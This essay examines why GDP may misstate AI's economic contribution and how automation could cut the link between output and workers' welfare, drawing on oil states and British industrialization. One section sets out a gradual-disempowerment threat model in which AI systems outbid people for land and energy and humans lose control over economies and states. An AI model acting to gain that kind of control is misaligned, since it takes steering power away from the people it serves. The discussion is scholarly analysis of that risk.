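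Spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. Little of this growth appears in GDP, partly because GDP counts only final goods and firms use most AI output to make other things. If every improvement in AI had gone straight into final goods, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present these figures as an upper bound, since nobody knows how much final output a better AI model makes possible.

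Conventional hedonic adjustment would be difficult for AI services, which can improve from month to month at the same price in ways that no list of features captures. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that the method works best for products with visible and fairly stable features, such as cars.

### Free output and work done at home

Coyle and Poquiz follow AI through the national accounts, from the data and computing power it uses to what firms and households do with the results, and ask what official statistics would record at each stage. They conclude that existing statistics would show an economic transformation only after long delays, but they don't estimate the total measurement error.

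National accounts record no household consumption when people use AI for free. In May 2025, ChatGPT had 15.5 million standard subscribers and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than 4 percent of users were paying for that plan. Korinek and McKelvey estimate output from computing power instead of revenue, so their figures include answers that nobody paid for.

AI can also move work out of the market, much as the Depression did. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement may no longer pay a doctor or a lawyer. Coyle and Poquiz warn that recorded output could then fall even if people get equal or better results. Total output can recover if people spend the savings on something else, as happened in the household example.

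Some countries publish separate accounts of household production, but these usually value unpaid work at the wage of someone who could be hired to do it. That method is less suitable when a machine does most of the work. Coyle and Poquiz suggest collecting more data on how people spend their time, which could reveal hours saved even when no money changes hands.

Statisticians often value government services by what they cost to provide. If AI lets an office process the same benefit claims with half the staff, a cost-based measure records less output.

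### Models and data as assets

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, classifies AI as a distinct type of software and recommends recording data as an asset. Recording something as an asset changes GDP because spending to create an asset counts as investment, whereas spending on inputs that a firm uses up within the year does not.

The new standard values data by adding up the costs of producing it, including labour, materials, wear on equipment and a mark-up for expected profit. Coyle and Poquiz accept that this is the most practical method, but note that the value of data also depends on the models it helps to train. A better model may make the same records far more useful without changing what they cost to produce.

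Cost is an even weaker guide when it falls quickly. Suppose a company spends $90 million on computing power to train a model, and a year later a rival trains an equally capable one for $30 million. Valued at cost, the second model counts as a third as much investment as the first unless the statistical office adjusts for the fall in price. Songs, images and software that AI generates at almost no cost would be valued at close to zero. Market prices don't solve the problem, because it is unclear what counts as one unit of music or whether an AI-generated song should count the same as one by Taylor Swift.

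### Nvidia's missing exports

American GDP can also omit AI output that firms sell at a high price. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) examines Nvidia, which designs chips in the United States, pays foreign firms to make them and sells most of them to server makers abroad. Suppose Nvidia pays $10,000 for the manufacture of a chip and sells it for $40,000, and an American data centre then buys it inside a server for $50,000:

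| | What the accounts should record | What they do record |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic spending | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The chip is already abroad when Nvidia sells it, so customs officers never record an export. The manufacturer doesn't buy the design, so no export of intellectual property appears either. Taiwan's accounts correctly exclude Nvidia's mark-up too, so no country's GDP includes it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis told Epoch AI that American customs documents contain no information on such sales.

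Nobody has data on the missing transactions, so Epoch AI used the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States as a proxy. By this measure, official figures have recently understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. If Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially, the error could reach almost 2 percentage points by the end of 2028. The estimate for the past year is much firmer than this projection because it rests on reported profits, while the projection depends on one company sustaining its extraordinary growth.

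Goldman Sachs had also estimated earlier that official figures understated AI's contribution (Fortune, 2025). The bank calculated that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, of which measured GDP included only $45 billion.

Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, does include Nvidia's earnings. It should equal GDP in theory, but it has its own errors, partly because people underreport their income. In early 2026 it was 0.9 percent lower than GDP. International guidelines issued in 2025 would correct the omission from GDP by counting Nvidia's overseas sales as American exports, but the bureau took five years to adopt the previous revision.

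### What people would accept to give up a free good

Correcting the export figures would improve GDP as a measure of production. GDP-B is meant to measure benefits instead. It adds the value of free goods to GDP, which researchers estimate by asking people how much money they would accept to go without those goods.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, tested the method on 2,885 American Facebook users. They offered each person a choice between keeping access and giving it up for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $1,000. To encourage honest answers, they told participants that one in 200 of them would have their choice carried out, and they monitored whether those who took the money stayed off the site. Half of users would have given up Facebook for a month for about $42 (95 percent confidence interval $33 to $54).

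With m for the payment that would compensate each user for a year without the service and N for the number of users, total income is:

T = nominal GDP + mN

In 2017, m was about $506 (twelve times the monthly value) and N was 202 million, so Facebook added $102 billion to a GDP of $19.4 trillion. It added nothing in 2003, before it existed. After adjusting for inflation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that including Facebook raised annual growth by 0.05 percentage points. A second method, which uses a reservation price to estimate consumer surplus, gave 0.11 percentage points.

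They also used an example to show how GDP and consumer surplus can move in opposite directions. Someone buys a camera and a phone one year, and the next year buys only a phone with a built-in camera, at the old phone's price. Consumer surplus rises by the price of the camera, and recorded spending falls by the same amount.

To value phone cameras, researchers asked 213 Dutch students how much money they would accept to have theirs sealed with tape for a month. The median was about €68, although such cameras cost only $20 to $35 to make. The paper's calculation adds 0.21 percentage points to annual growth, but its abstract gives 0.63, so the size of the effect is unclear. The students may also not have been typical.

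*Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a blog post, reports a similar calculation for generative AI by Collis and Brynjolfsson. American users said they would need an average of $98 to go without these tools for a month. With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, or 0.33 percent of GDP. In a talk titled *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson (2025) gave a median of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone. The figures are compatible because a few enthusiasts can raise an average well above the median, and the $98 covers all generative AI tools.

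### Objections to GDP-B and quality-adjusted output

GDP-B depends heavily on how researchers handle extreme answers. More than a fifth of participants valued Facebook at over $1,000 a month. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out the lowest and highest offers, they estimated a reservation price of $2,152 a year and a total welfare gain of $231 billion. Including them raised these estimates to $8,126 and $1,013 billion. The students' answers clustered around round numbers. 41 percent would have refused €100 for their camera, but the share willing to accept jumped once the offer exceeded €100. Brynjolfsson lists newer problems with online surveys, including professional respondents and people who use language models to answer.

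Adding up the amounts people would accept to give up individual goods can understate what those goods are worth together. Someone might give up either of two map services for almost nothing but demand a large sum to lose both. Brynjolfsson's preliminary results put the surplus from 24 categories of digital goods at about $900 per month, or 18 percent of average income. This estimate accounts for substitution within each category but not between categories such as social media and news.

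GDP-B also mixes two ways of valuing goods. It mixes them because GDP counts paid goods at their market price, which is usually less than buyers would be willing to pay, while GDP-B counts free goods at what people would demand to give them up. Running water and electricity were among the most valued items in Brynjolfsson's wider survey, but GDP counts them only at what people pay. Including the surplus from Facebook but not from water would exaggerate Facebook's importance. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues are therefore extending their surveys to hundreds of ordinary goods.

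Some economists object that GDP is supposed to measure production, not welfare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree and give this as the reason for a separate measure. A finance ministry estimating tax revenue needs to know what people sell, and the surplus from a free chatbot is harder to tax than a wage. Publishing GDP-B beside GDP would meet this objection, but it would leave open whether requiring payment to give something up shows that the thing is good for people.

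Quality-adjusted AI output can mislead in a different way, because it can rise much faster than the benefit people get from it. Korinek and McKelvey also calculated an "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as a separate economy that imports electricity and labour and exports answers. At current prices it was about $250 billion in 2025, comparable to the revenue of American passenger airlines. At 2023 prices it was $31 trillion, more than American GDP in 2024. The second figure greatly overstates what Americans gained, because it values each answer as if answers were still as scarce as in 2023. People use many of the extra answers for minor tasks that they would not have paid 2023 prices to complete.

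Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that benchmark scores may be a poor guide to economic value. Some uses of AI may also cancel each other out. An opinion piece in the Gulf Times describes rival law firms that both use AI to search every precedent, so neither gains a lasting advantage. A quality adjustment based on benchmarks would count both firms' better research as more output, even if their clients were no better off.

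### Errors that grow with the speed of change

An error matters less for comparisons over time if it stays constant, as with the housework that national income leaves out. Even if the consumer price index had always overstated inflation by 1.1 points, economists could still tell decades of fast growth from decades of slow growth. Korinek and McKelvey cite studies of the internet era that found real but modest mismeasurement, too small to explain the slowdown in productivity.

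Missed price falls cause larger errors in recorded growth when prices fall faster. Suppose AI services make up a constant 1 percent of final spending and the price index records no change in their price. If the true price falls by 20 percent a year, recorded growth is about 0.2 points too low. If it falls by 94 percent, recorded growth is about 2.8 points too low. The error also grows with AI's share of spending. Light, at 0.72 percent of spending, never had much effect on the total even though its price fell a long way.

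Free goods and Nvidia's exports distort growth only while the missing amount is growing relative to GDP. If Nvidia's profits levelled off, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would soon be about right. Moving 1 percent of all spending to free services each year could lower recorded growth by up to a percentage point until the move was complete. Slow revisions make these distortions worse because a five-year delay, which matters little for a stable industry, could last for most of a boom.

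Noise in survey answers and the mixing of prices with surplus would exist even in an economy that never changed. But faster change makes surveys go out of date sooner. An estimate of the value of today's chatbot is a poor guide to the value of next year's, so researchers would have to repeat their experiments more often.

The largest change could come when AI competes directly with human workers. Earlier digital technology mostly helped people do their jobs, so the limited supply of human time and attention held back its effect on output. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that if AI replaces labour more broadly, customers may compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's model, and its price may fall more slowly. Much more of AI's growing capacity would then appear in nominal revenue and GDP. Recorded growth could jump even if AI output were growing no faster than before.

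## Output that no longer depends on workers

AI that replaces workers could make GDP grow quickly while breaking the main link between output and people's lives. In the economies where GDP tracked welfare, producing more required human work, so most people earned a share of the output by helping to make it. An economy run by machines would be the clearest candidate for a change of regime, because even if statisticians measured its output perfectly, that output would reach people through a different process.

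### Four channels from output to people

When production needs workers, output reaches people in at least four ways:

- Wages. Firms have to pay people to get work done, and most households live mainly on that pay.
- Taxes on wages. Governments raise much of their revenue from earnings, so they gain when people are employed and productive.
- Bargaining power. Workers can strike or leave, and soldiers and police can refuse orders.
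- Health and education. A state that depends on workers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and teach them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education for this reason and became democracies about two generations later.

Suppose machines can do all the work people do, for less. Employers will pay people no more than the machines cost. The government can tax capital instead of wages, so its budget doesn't have to shrink, but its revenue no longer depends on whether most citizens prosper. A strike doesn't stop production. Schools and hospitals still help the people who use them, but they no longer raise output.

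Voters can still demand schools and hospitals, and a government may provide them because it cares about its citizens. But a government that cares only about money and power loses its main reason to provide them once output no longer depends on workers. Earlier machines never removed that reason. In early industrial Britain, for example, wages lagged behind output for decades, but the factories still needed workers.

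### Output triples and wages halve

Suppose real output rises from 100 to 300 while the labour share falls from 60 to 10 percent and the population stays the same. Total wages fall from 60 to 30, and income from capital rises from 40 to 270.

How working households fare depends on how much capital they own and what they receive in transfers. The last column of the table assumes that the government taxes all capital income at 20 percent after the change and pays the proceeds to working households, and that this does not reduce output.

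| Share of capital owned by working households | Income before | Income after | Income after, with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 30 | 84 |
| 10% | 64 | 57 | 106 |
| 50% | 80 | 165 | 192 |

Without transfers, working households need to own about 13 percent of the capital to avoid a loss. If they own none, a tax of 11 percent on capital income would replace their lost wages, and a tax of 56 percent would let their income triple along with output.

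GDP triples in every row. Before the change, working households received between 60 and 80 regardless of what they owned, so GDP was a fair guide to their income. Afterwards they receive between 30 and 192, and their income is hard to infer from GDP.

### Models of wages under automation

The example assumes that wages fall, but a lower labour share can also go with higher wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, further automation raises wages.

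A standard textbook formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, shows how this works. If k is capital per worker and s is the labour share, output per worker is k^(1−s) and the wage is s × k^(1−s). With 10 units of capital per worker, the results are:

| Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.51 |
| 43% | 3.7 | 1.60 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 0.79 |

At first output grows faster than labour's share shrinks, so the wage rises. The wage peaks when labour's share is 43 percent, then falls to about half its starting level when the share reaches 10 percent. But if capital per worker rose to 100 units while the share fell to 10 percent, the wage would be about four times its starting level.

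Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximizing level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. They also attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share. These estimates come from economies where labour still received a large part of income, so they are more relevant to the top of the table than the bottom.

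*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. In its model, AI reduces that share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, exceeds 1. Wages fall only if AI is a very close substitute for labour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies the extreme case, in which computers can do all work, including physical work through machines they control, and computing power grows without limit. People can still earn wages, because employing them saves computing power that has other uses. When machines do at least some of every kind of work, output is:

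Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Total wages are A × H. Suppose A is 1, H is 100 and Q rises from 100 to 900. Output rises from 200 to 1,000, but wages stay at 100, so the labour share falls from 50 to 10 percent. As Q keeps growing, the share approaches zero.

Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed, though they would no longer grow with output. Some people could still lose a lot, since those whose skills take little computing power to replicate would earn little. The economy may be far from this limit. Restrepo estimates that existing computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second in total, and a human brain 10¹⁵ or more. If brain capacity is the right measure, eight billion people have at least 8,000 times the computing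 power of those computers.

Wages could also collapse before full automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes the approach to full automation as a race between the loss of tasks that require humans, which lowers labour income, and AI that makes the remaining workers more productive, which can hold it up. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines take over every task. Rising wages during partial automation can therefore precede either good or bad outcomes.

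### Labour shares and pay so far

The American labour share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The record low of 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026 continues a long decline. Another measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers will probably receive under half of American income over 2026 as a whole, which has not happened in any other year since 1929. The 49.6 percent figure is lower partly because it covers the whole economy, including income from housing, and leaves out the earnings of the self-employed.

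Kulveit and colleagues write that the labour share stayed close to 60 percent for over a century, but these figures no longer fit that pattern.

Real hourly compensation in American nonfarm businesses still grew by 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and hours worked grew by 0.2 percent. Workers as a group therefore earned about 1.2 percent more, while output grew by 2.3 percent. From 2023 through 2025, output per hour rose by about 7.7 percent and real hourly pay by about 3.7 percent. Part of that gap arises because the bureau adjusts pay and output for inflation with different price indices. Household income also includes dividends, rents and government benefits, so the labour share alone can't show how families fared.

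AI probably explains little of the long decline, which started well before it. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026). The American economy has moved slowly towards the conditions in the example above, but people still do most of its work, and total real pay is still growing.

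### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has had that need. If AI removes it, people also become less able to steer these systems, since they have less money to spend and less labour to withhold.

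This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to faster competitors, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. People stop learning skills that machines will soon have, which makes the machines more necessary. Changes in one area also affect the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

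The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich by today's standards, through ownership or public payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. Eventually almost all activity might go into building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. GDP could grow rapidly in both cases.

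Absolute disempowerment also shows a limit of Restrepo's result, because a wage that is higher when measured in average output may still buy less food if the price of land rises enough.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead cause enough political or economic disruption to slow that progress.

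### Can owners, voters and law keep income flowing?

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still have an income if wages disappeared. People own the machines, so by default they receive the income the machines produce. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to humans. Even if competition forces owners to let AI run their businesses without supervision, those owners can still keep the businesses.

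Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people. Another possibility is that all humans lose power even though developers can make AI do what people intend. He guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and he thinks a gradual problem would leave time to respond. His argument gives more support to the claim that some people will stay rich than to the claim that GDP will keep tracking welfare. If a small minority owns nearly all the capital, most households are in the first row of the earlier table.

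Kulveit answered in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it more than they do now. Davidson asked why, given that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership guarantees control, noting that British tax collectors still work in the king's name but he has little say over the money. A commenter objected that it took a civil war and a revolution to strip English kings of their power.

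Another answer, from the legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026), is to create corporations that humans would own and through which AI agents would act. The paper argues that someone must receive the returns from automation, and that governments could direct them to people who lose their jobs. The 20 percent tax in the example shows that this transfer is easy to calculate, so the difficulty is whether governments would keep choosing to make it.

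People can vote without having a job, which is a good reason to expect redistribution to survive in democracies. But *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that democracies redistribute partly out of geopolitical self-interest, because national power depends on a strong economy. It also suggests that the distribution of wealth could freeze after the transition, leaving people who started without capital permanently behind. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI output, argues that governments should pass such laws before they lose the incentive.

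### Oil states as the nearest observed case

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics, and that rulers can use this revenue to keep elites and the army loyal.

Equatorial Guinea fits this account. Offshore oil made it one of Africa's richest countries per person from the late 1990s, but its people's health and schooling stayed close to those of much poorer countries. The usual counterexample is Norway, whose people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. It taxes oil profits at 78 percent, saves much of the revenue in a public fund and normally spends only about 3 percent of the fund each year.

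Norway was already a democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969, which supports the case for making rules before a windfall arrives. But most Norwegian adults have jobs, and the state still taxes their wages. Norway's success therefore shows only that a country can share resource income widely while it still needs workers.

Autocracies don't always neglect their citizens either. *Position* claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. In 2010 the United Nations ranked Oman first among 135 countries for progress in health, schooling and income since 1970.

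Cross-country studies disagree about whether such a "resource curse" exists. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found in 1995 that countries with large resource exports relative to GDP in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte objected in 2008 that this ratio is also high where the rest of the economy has failed. When they measured the value of resources in the ground instead, they found no curse. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in 2006 that resources slowed growth mainly in countries with weak institutions.

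The evidence on politics is also divided. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian.

Even a settled answer would apply only partly to AI. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and police, and those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. A state with automated security forces would not face that risk, so the record of oil states may understate the danger. The record may also overstate the danger, because many oil states were poor and had weak institutions when the money arrived, whereas several of the countries leading in AI are rich democracies.

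## Early industrialization: output rose while many lives got worse

Britain's change into the first industrial economy, between about 1780 and 1850, is an older test of whether output keeps tracking welfare when production methods change. Output per worker rose during that period, but most estimates show workers' pay rising more slowly, and the growing towns were among the deadliest places in the country to live. Historians still disagree about how far living standards suffered. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* traces the modern debate to a 1949 paper by T. S. Ashton, who concluded that real wages rose after 1820. The best-known exchanges came about a decade later, between the pessimist Eric Hobsbawm and the optimist Max Hartwell.

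### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels published a book accusing English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) used Engels's name for the decades when wages lagged behind output. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

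The wage figure comes from the historian Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), which also adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. Feinstein concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Allen explains both the pause and its end with a model of the whole economy:

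1. New techniques let each worker do more, which had much the same effect as adding workers.
2. The extra work needed more equipment, buildings and housing, because employers could rarely make do with less capital by using more labour.
3. Capital became scarce. The return on it rose from about 10 percent a year to over 20 percent, and its share of national income doubled.
4. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. Higher profits therefore led to more investment.
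5. By the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise in line with productivity.

Landlords saved about 14 percent of their rents. Combined with Allen's income shares for 1770 and 1850, these saving rates imply that total saving rose from about 7 percent to about 10 percent of national income, close to the recorded rise in investment.

Allen fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. When he ran it without population growth, the lag in wages almost disappeared, because the economy no longer had to equip and house so many new workers. Fast technical progress and fast population growth were both necessary for the lag.

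### How large was the gap?

Estimates of growth between 1780 and 1840 differ widely, especially for wages:

| Measure | Estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Allen | 46% |
| | Crafts, correcting Allen's calculation | 39% |
| | Broadberry and colleagues | 38% |
| Real wages | Feinstein | 12% |
| | Feinstein's pay, Allen's prices | 18% |
| | Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
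| | Clark | 47% |

In Gregory Clark's figures, wages kept up with output over the period as a whole. Allen points out that Clark's wage index still shows wage growth pausing during the industrial revolution, and that using it would weaken the case for Engels' pause but not overturn it. Much of Clark's disagreement with Feinstein is about the cost of living. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen built a price index from what he judged the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's.

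In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) kept Allen's wage series but compared it with newer estimates of output. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 16 percent and real wages by 12 percent, so the two stayed fairly close. By 1840, output per worker had risen 44 percent since 1770 and real wages 27 percent, but by 1850 the increases were 54 and 49 percent. On these figures, the serious gap lasted about two decades.

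Crafts also rejects the claim that labour's share of income fell. To calculate that share, he compares wages with the prices of everything the country produced, including large amounts of cotton cloth for export. The price of that cloth was falling quickly, so wages rose faster relative to the prices of what British workers made than to the prices of what they bought. Labour's share was 61 percent in 1770 and 60 percent in 1860, after a dip in the late eighteenth century. Capital's share rose from 17 to 31 percent, mostly offset by a fall in landowners' share.

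The prices workers paid are a better guide to their welfare than the prices their employers received. Cheaper cotton gave working families cheaper clothes and bedding, which is part of the optimists' case. But families spent most of their money on food, and much of the benefit of cheap cloth went to buyers abroad.

Wages might also have done much worse without industrialization. Population growth rose from 0.36 percent a year before 1770 to 1.13 percent over the next 50 years. Crafts calculates that in earlier times such an increase would have cut real wages by about 25 percent. A small rise in real wages was therefore a good result by the standards of the past, though disappointing compared with the growth of output.

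The economic historians Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán and Herman de Jong have combined consumption, health, working time and inequality into a single estimate of English welfare, which gives the optimists some support. As in Jones and Klenow's comparison of countries, a gain in one part of life can offset a loss in another. The result therefore depends on the weight given to each part, and the average can improve while some groups' lives get worse.

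### Life expectancy in industrial towns

Wages don't measure how long people lived. In 1998 Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in towns of more than 100,000 people was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, compared with about 40 in the country as a whole. In *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport* (2020), they maintain that mortality rose in fast-growing industrial towns during the second quarter of the century. Conditions eased somewhat in the 1850s, but sustained improvement began only in the 1870s.

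Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, doubts that the deterioration was so sharp. The estimate for the 1830s relies entirely on Glasgow, and the one for the 1840s on Liverpool and Manchester. The Liverpool figure covers a single year, and the Manchester figure leaves out the healthier outskirts that later figures include. Using seven years of deaths and more comparable districts, Davenport calculated an average life expectancy of 33 years in seven large towns in 1838–44. It was also 33 in the 1850s and 1860s, and reached 39 in the 1890s.

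Davenport does find that more children aged one to four died from the 1830s onwards, but deaths also rose in rural parts of England and later in Stockholm, which had grown little. Davenport attributes much of the increase to a more dangerous form of scarlet fever, which caused about one in seven deaths at those ages in England and Wales between 1851 and 1880. Szreter and Mooney reply that scarlet fever had little recorded effect until the 1840s and was deadliest from the 1850s, at least a decade after the towns had deteriorated. Davenport defended the original argument in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2021). No comparable records exist for large English towns before 1838, so nobody can directly measure how much those towns changed between the 1820s and the 1830s.

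The national trend is less disputed. Life expectancy in England rose between about 1760 and 1820, then stayed roughly level until the 1870s, even though output per worker rose by about 42 percent between 1820 and 1860, by Crafts's figures.

Migration to towns could have held down the national average even if no town became more dangerous. Suppose life expectancy is 45 years in the countryside and 33 in large towns. If a third of the population moves from the countryside to large towns, the average falls by four years. But life expectancy in towns had been even lower a century earlier, with estimates for London in the first half of the eighteenth century between 18 and 22 years.

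### Were people getting shorter?

Adult height partly reflects nutrition and disease in childhood, so historians use it to study living standards where other records are poor. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found that average height fell among British military recruits born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. Stephen Nicholas and Richard Steckel found that heights also fell among English convicts born after 1780. In the United States, soldiers born late in the nineteenth century were shorter than those born around 1830, by an inch or more in some estimates, even though income per person had grown. Economic historians call the start of this decline the antebellum puzzle.

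Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz objected in 2017 that soldiers and prisoners were not a random sample of the population. The British and American armies relied mainly on volunteers, and taller men tended to have better-paid alternatives. As civilian wages rose, fewer tall men would have enlisted. Suppose half of all men are 66 inches tall and half are 68. If both groups enlist at the same rate, the average soldier is 67 inches tall. If the taller men become half as likely to enlist, the average falls by a third of an inch, even though heights in the population haven't changed.

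Bodenhorn and his colleagues reported that falling heights appear mainly in samples with this kind of selection. They also tested four samples for selection by checking whether the average height of men born in the same year varied with when they enlisted or entered prison. They found strong evidence of selection in all four.

John Komlos and Brian A'Hearn replied that heights also fell in groups with quite different reasons for joining, such as cadets at the West Point military academy. Ariell Zimran linked American soldiers to census records to estimate how the men who enlisted differed from those who didn't. After correcting for selection, he still found that men born in 1860 were on average 0.64 inches shorter than men born in 1832. The objection was partly right, because his correction changed the path of the decline. The British evidence has had no correction as direct as Zimran's and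 is less certain.

Most Americans still lived in the countryside, so factories and slums cannot fully explain why Americans became shorter. Davenport cites research by Michael Haines and colleagues suggesting that trade with distant markets exposed rural people to more infectious disease and may have led farming families to sell food they would once have eaten.

### Which causes came from the pursuit of output?

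Some of the harm followed directly from firms' efforts to produce more at lower cost. Handloom weavers are the clearest case. Machine spinning made yarn cheap, and the number of weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then power looms replaced them, and by 1850 only 43,000 remained. Their weekly pay peaked at 276 pence in 1805 and fell to 75 pence by 1830, the same as in 1770. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 9 to 15 percent between 1798 and 1846, but this was little help to weavers who couldn't move into the new jobs.

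Crowding had a similar origin. Factories drew workers into towns faster than anyone built decent housing, and building sewers did not increase a mill's sales. Providing clean water used money that owners could otherwise invest or keep, which made it the kind of omitted attribute that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. In Allen's account, too, rapid technical change directly caused the shortage of capital.

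Other causes were independent of industry. Bad harvests and the wars with France raised food prices until 1815, and the Corn Laws then kept grain expensive until 1846 for the benefit of landowners. Allen considers these secondary because his model reproduces the path of wages without them. They therefore weren't needed to produce the pause in wage growth, but they could still have made it worse. Scarlet fever may also have become more virulent for reasons unrelated to industry, though crowded towns helped it spread.

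Industrial growth eroded an older form of protection for workers, most of whom had no vote even before industrialization. According to Szreter's *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, England had an unusually effective system of poor relief, paid for by a tax on property in every parish. Rapid migration left many townspeople unknown to the authorities and without a recognized claim to help. In 1834 Parliament tightened the rules, and spending on relief fell from about 2 to 1 percent of national income.

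### How the link was restored

Wages recovered before most of the political reforms had taken full effect. If Allen is right, the main cause was the accumulation of capital, which took roughly half a century to catch up with the acceleration in technology after 1800. The reforms did more for working hours, health and political influence, and they were slow as well:

| Reform | Early step | Broader change | Years between |
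|---|---|---|---|
| Factory law | Limits on apprentices' hours in mills, 1802 | Ten-hour day for women and young people in textile mills, 1847 | 45 |
| Unions | End of the general ban, 1824 | Secure legal status, 1871 | 47 |
| The vote | About a fifth of men, 1832 | About four times as many, by 1884 | 52 |
| Sanitation | Edwin Chadwick's report, 1842 | Heavy municipal spending, from about 1870 | 28 |

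The first factory law had little effect because it lacked professional inspectors, which Parliament provided only in 1833. Unions can't have started the wage recovery by themselves, because they remained legally insecure until well after it began. But they later campaigned for the vote and helped workers claim a share of growth.

Sanitation is an example of how a known problem could persist for decades. Chadwick, a civil servant, documented the filth of the towns in 1842 and secured a Public Health Act in 1848. Local property owners would have had to pay for the new water supplies and sewers, and most refused. Those who could afford it moved to the suburbs. By 1854 opponents had driven Chadwick out of government.

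The voting reforms of 1867 to 1884 changed this balance, because many of the new voters owned no property and did not pay the local tax directly. In Birmingham, Joseph Chamberlain won their support for public services. His council borrowed to take over local monopolies and spent the profits on the town. Other cities followed, and in 1905 local governments briefly spent more than the central government did.

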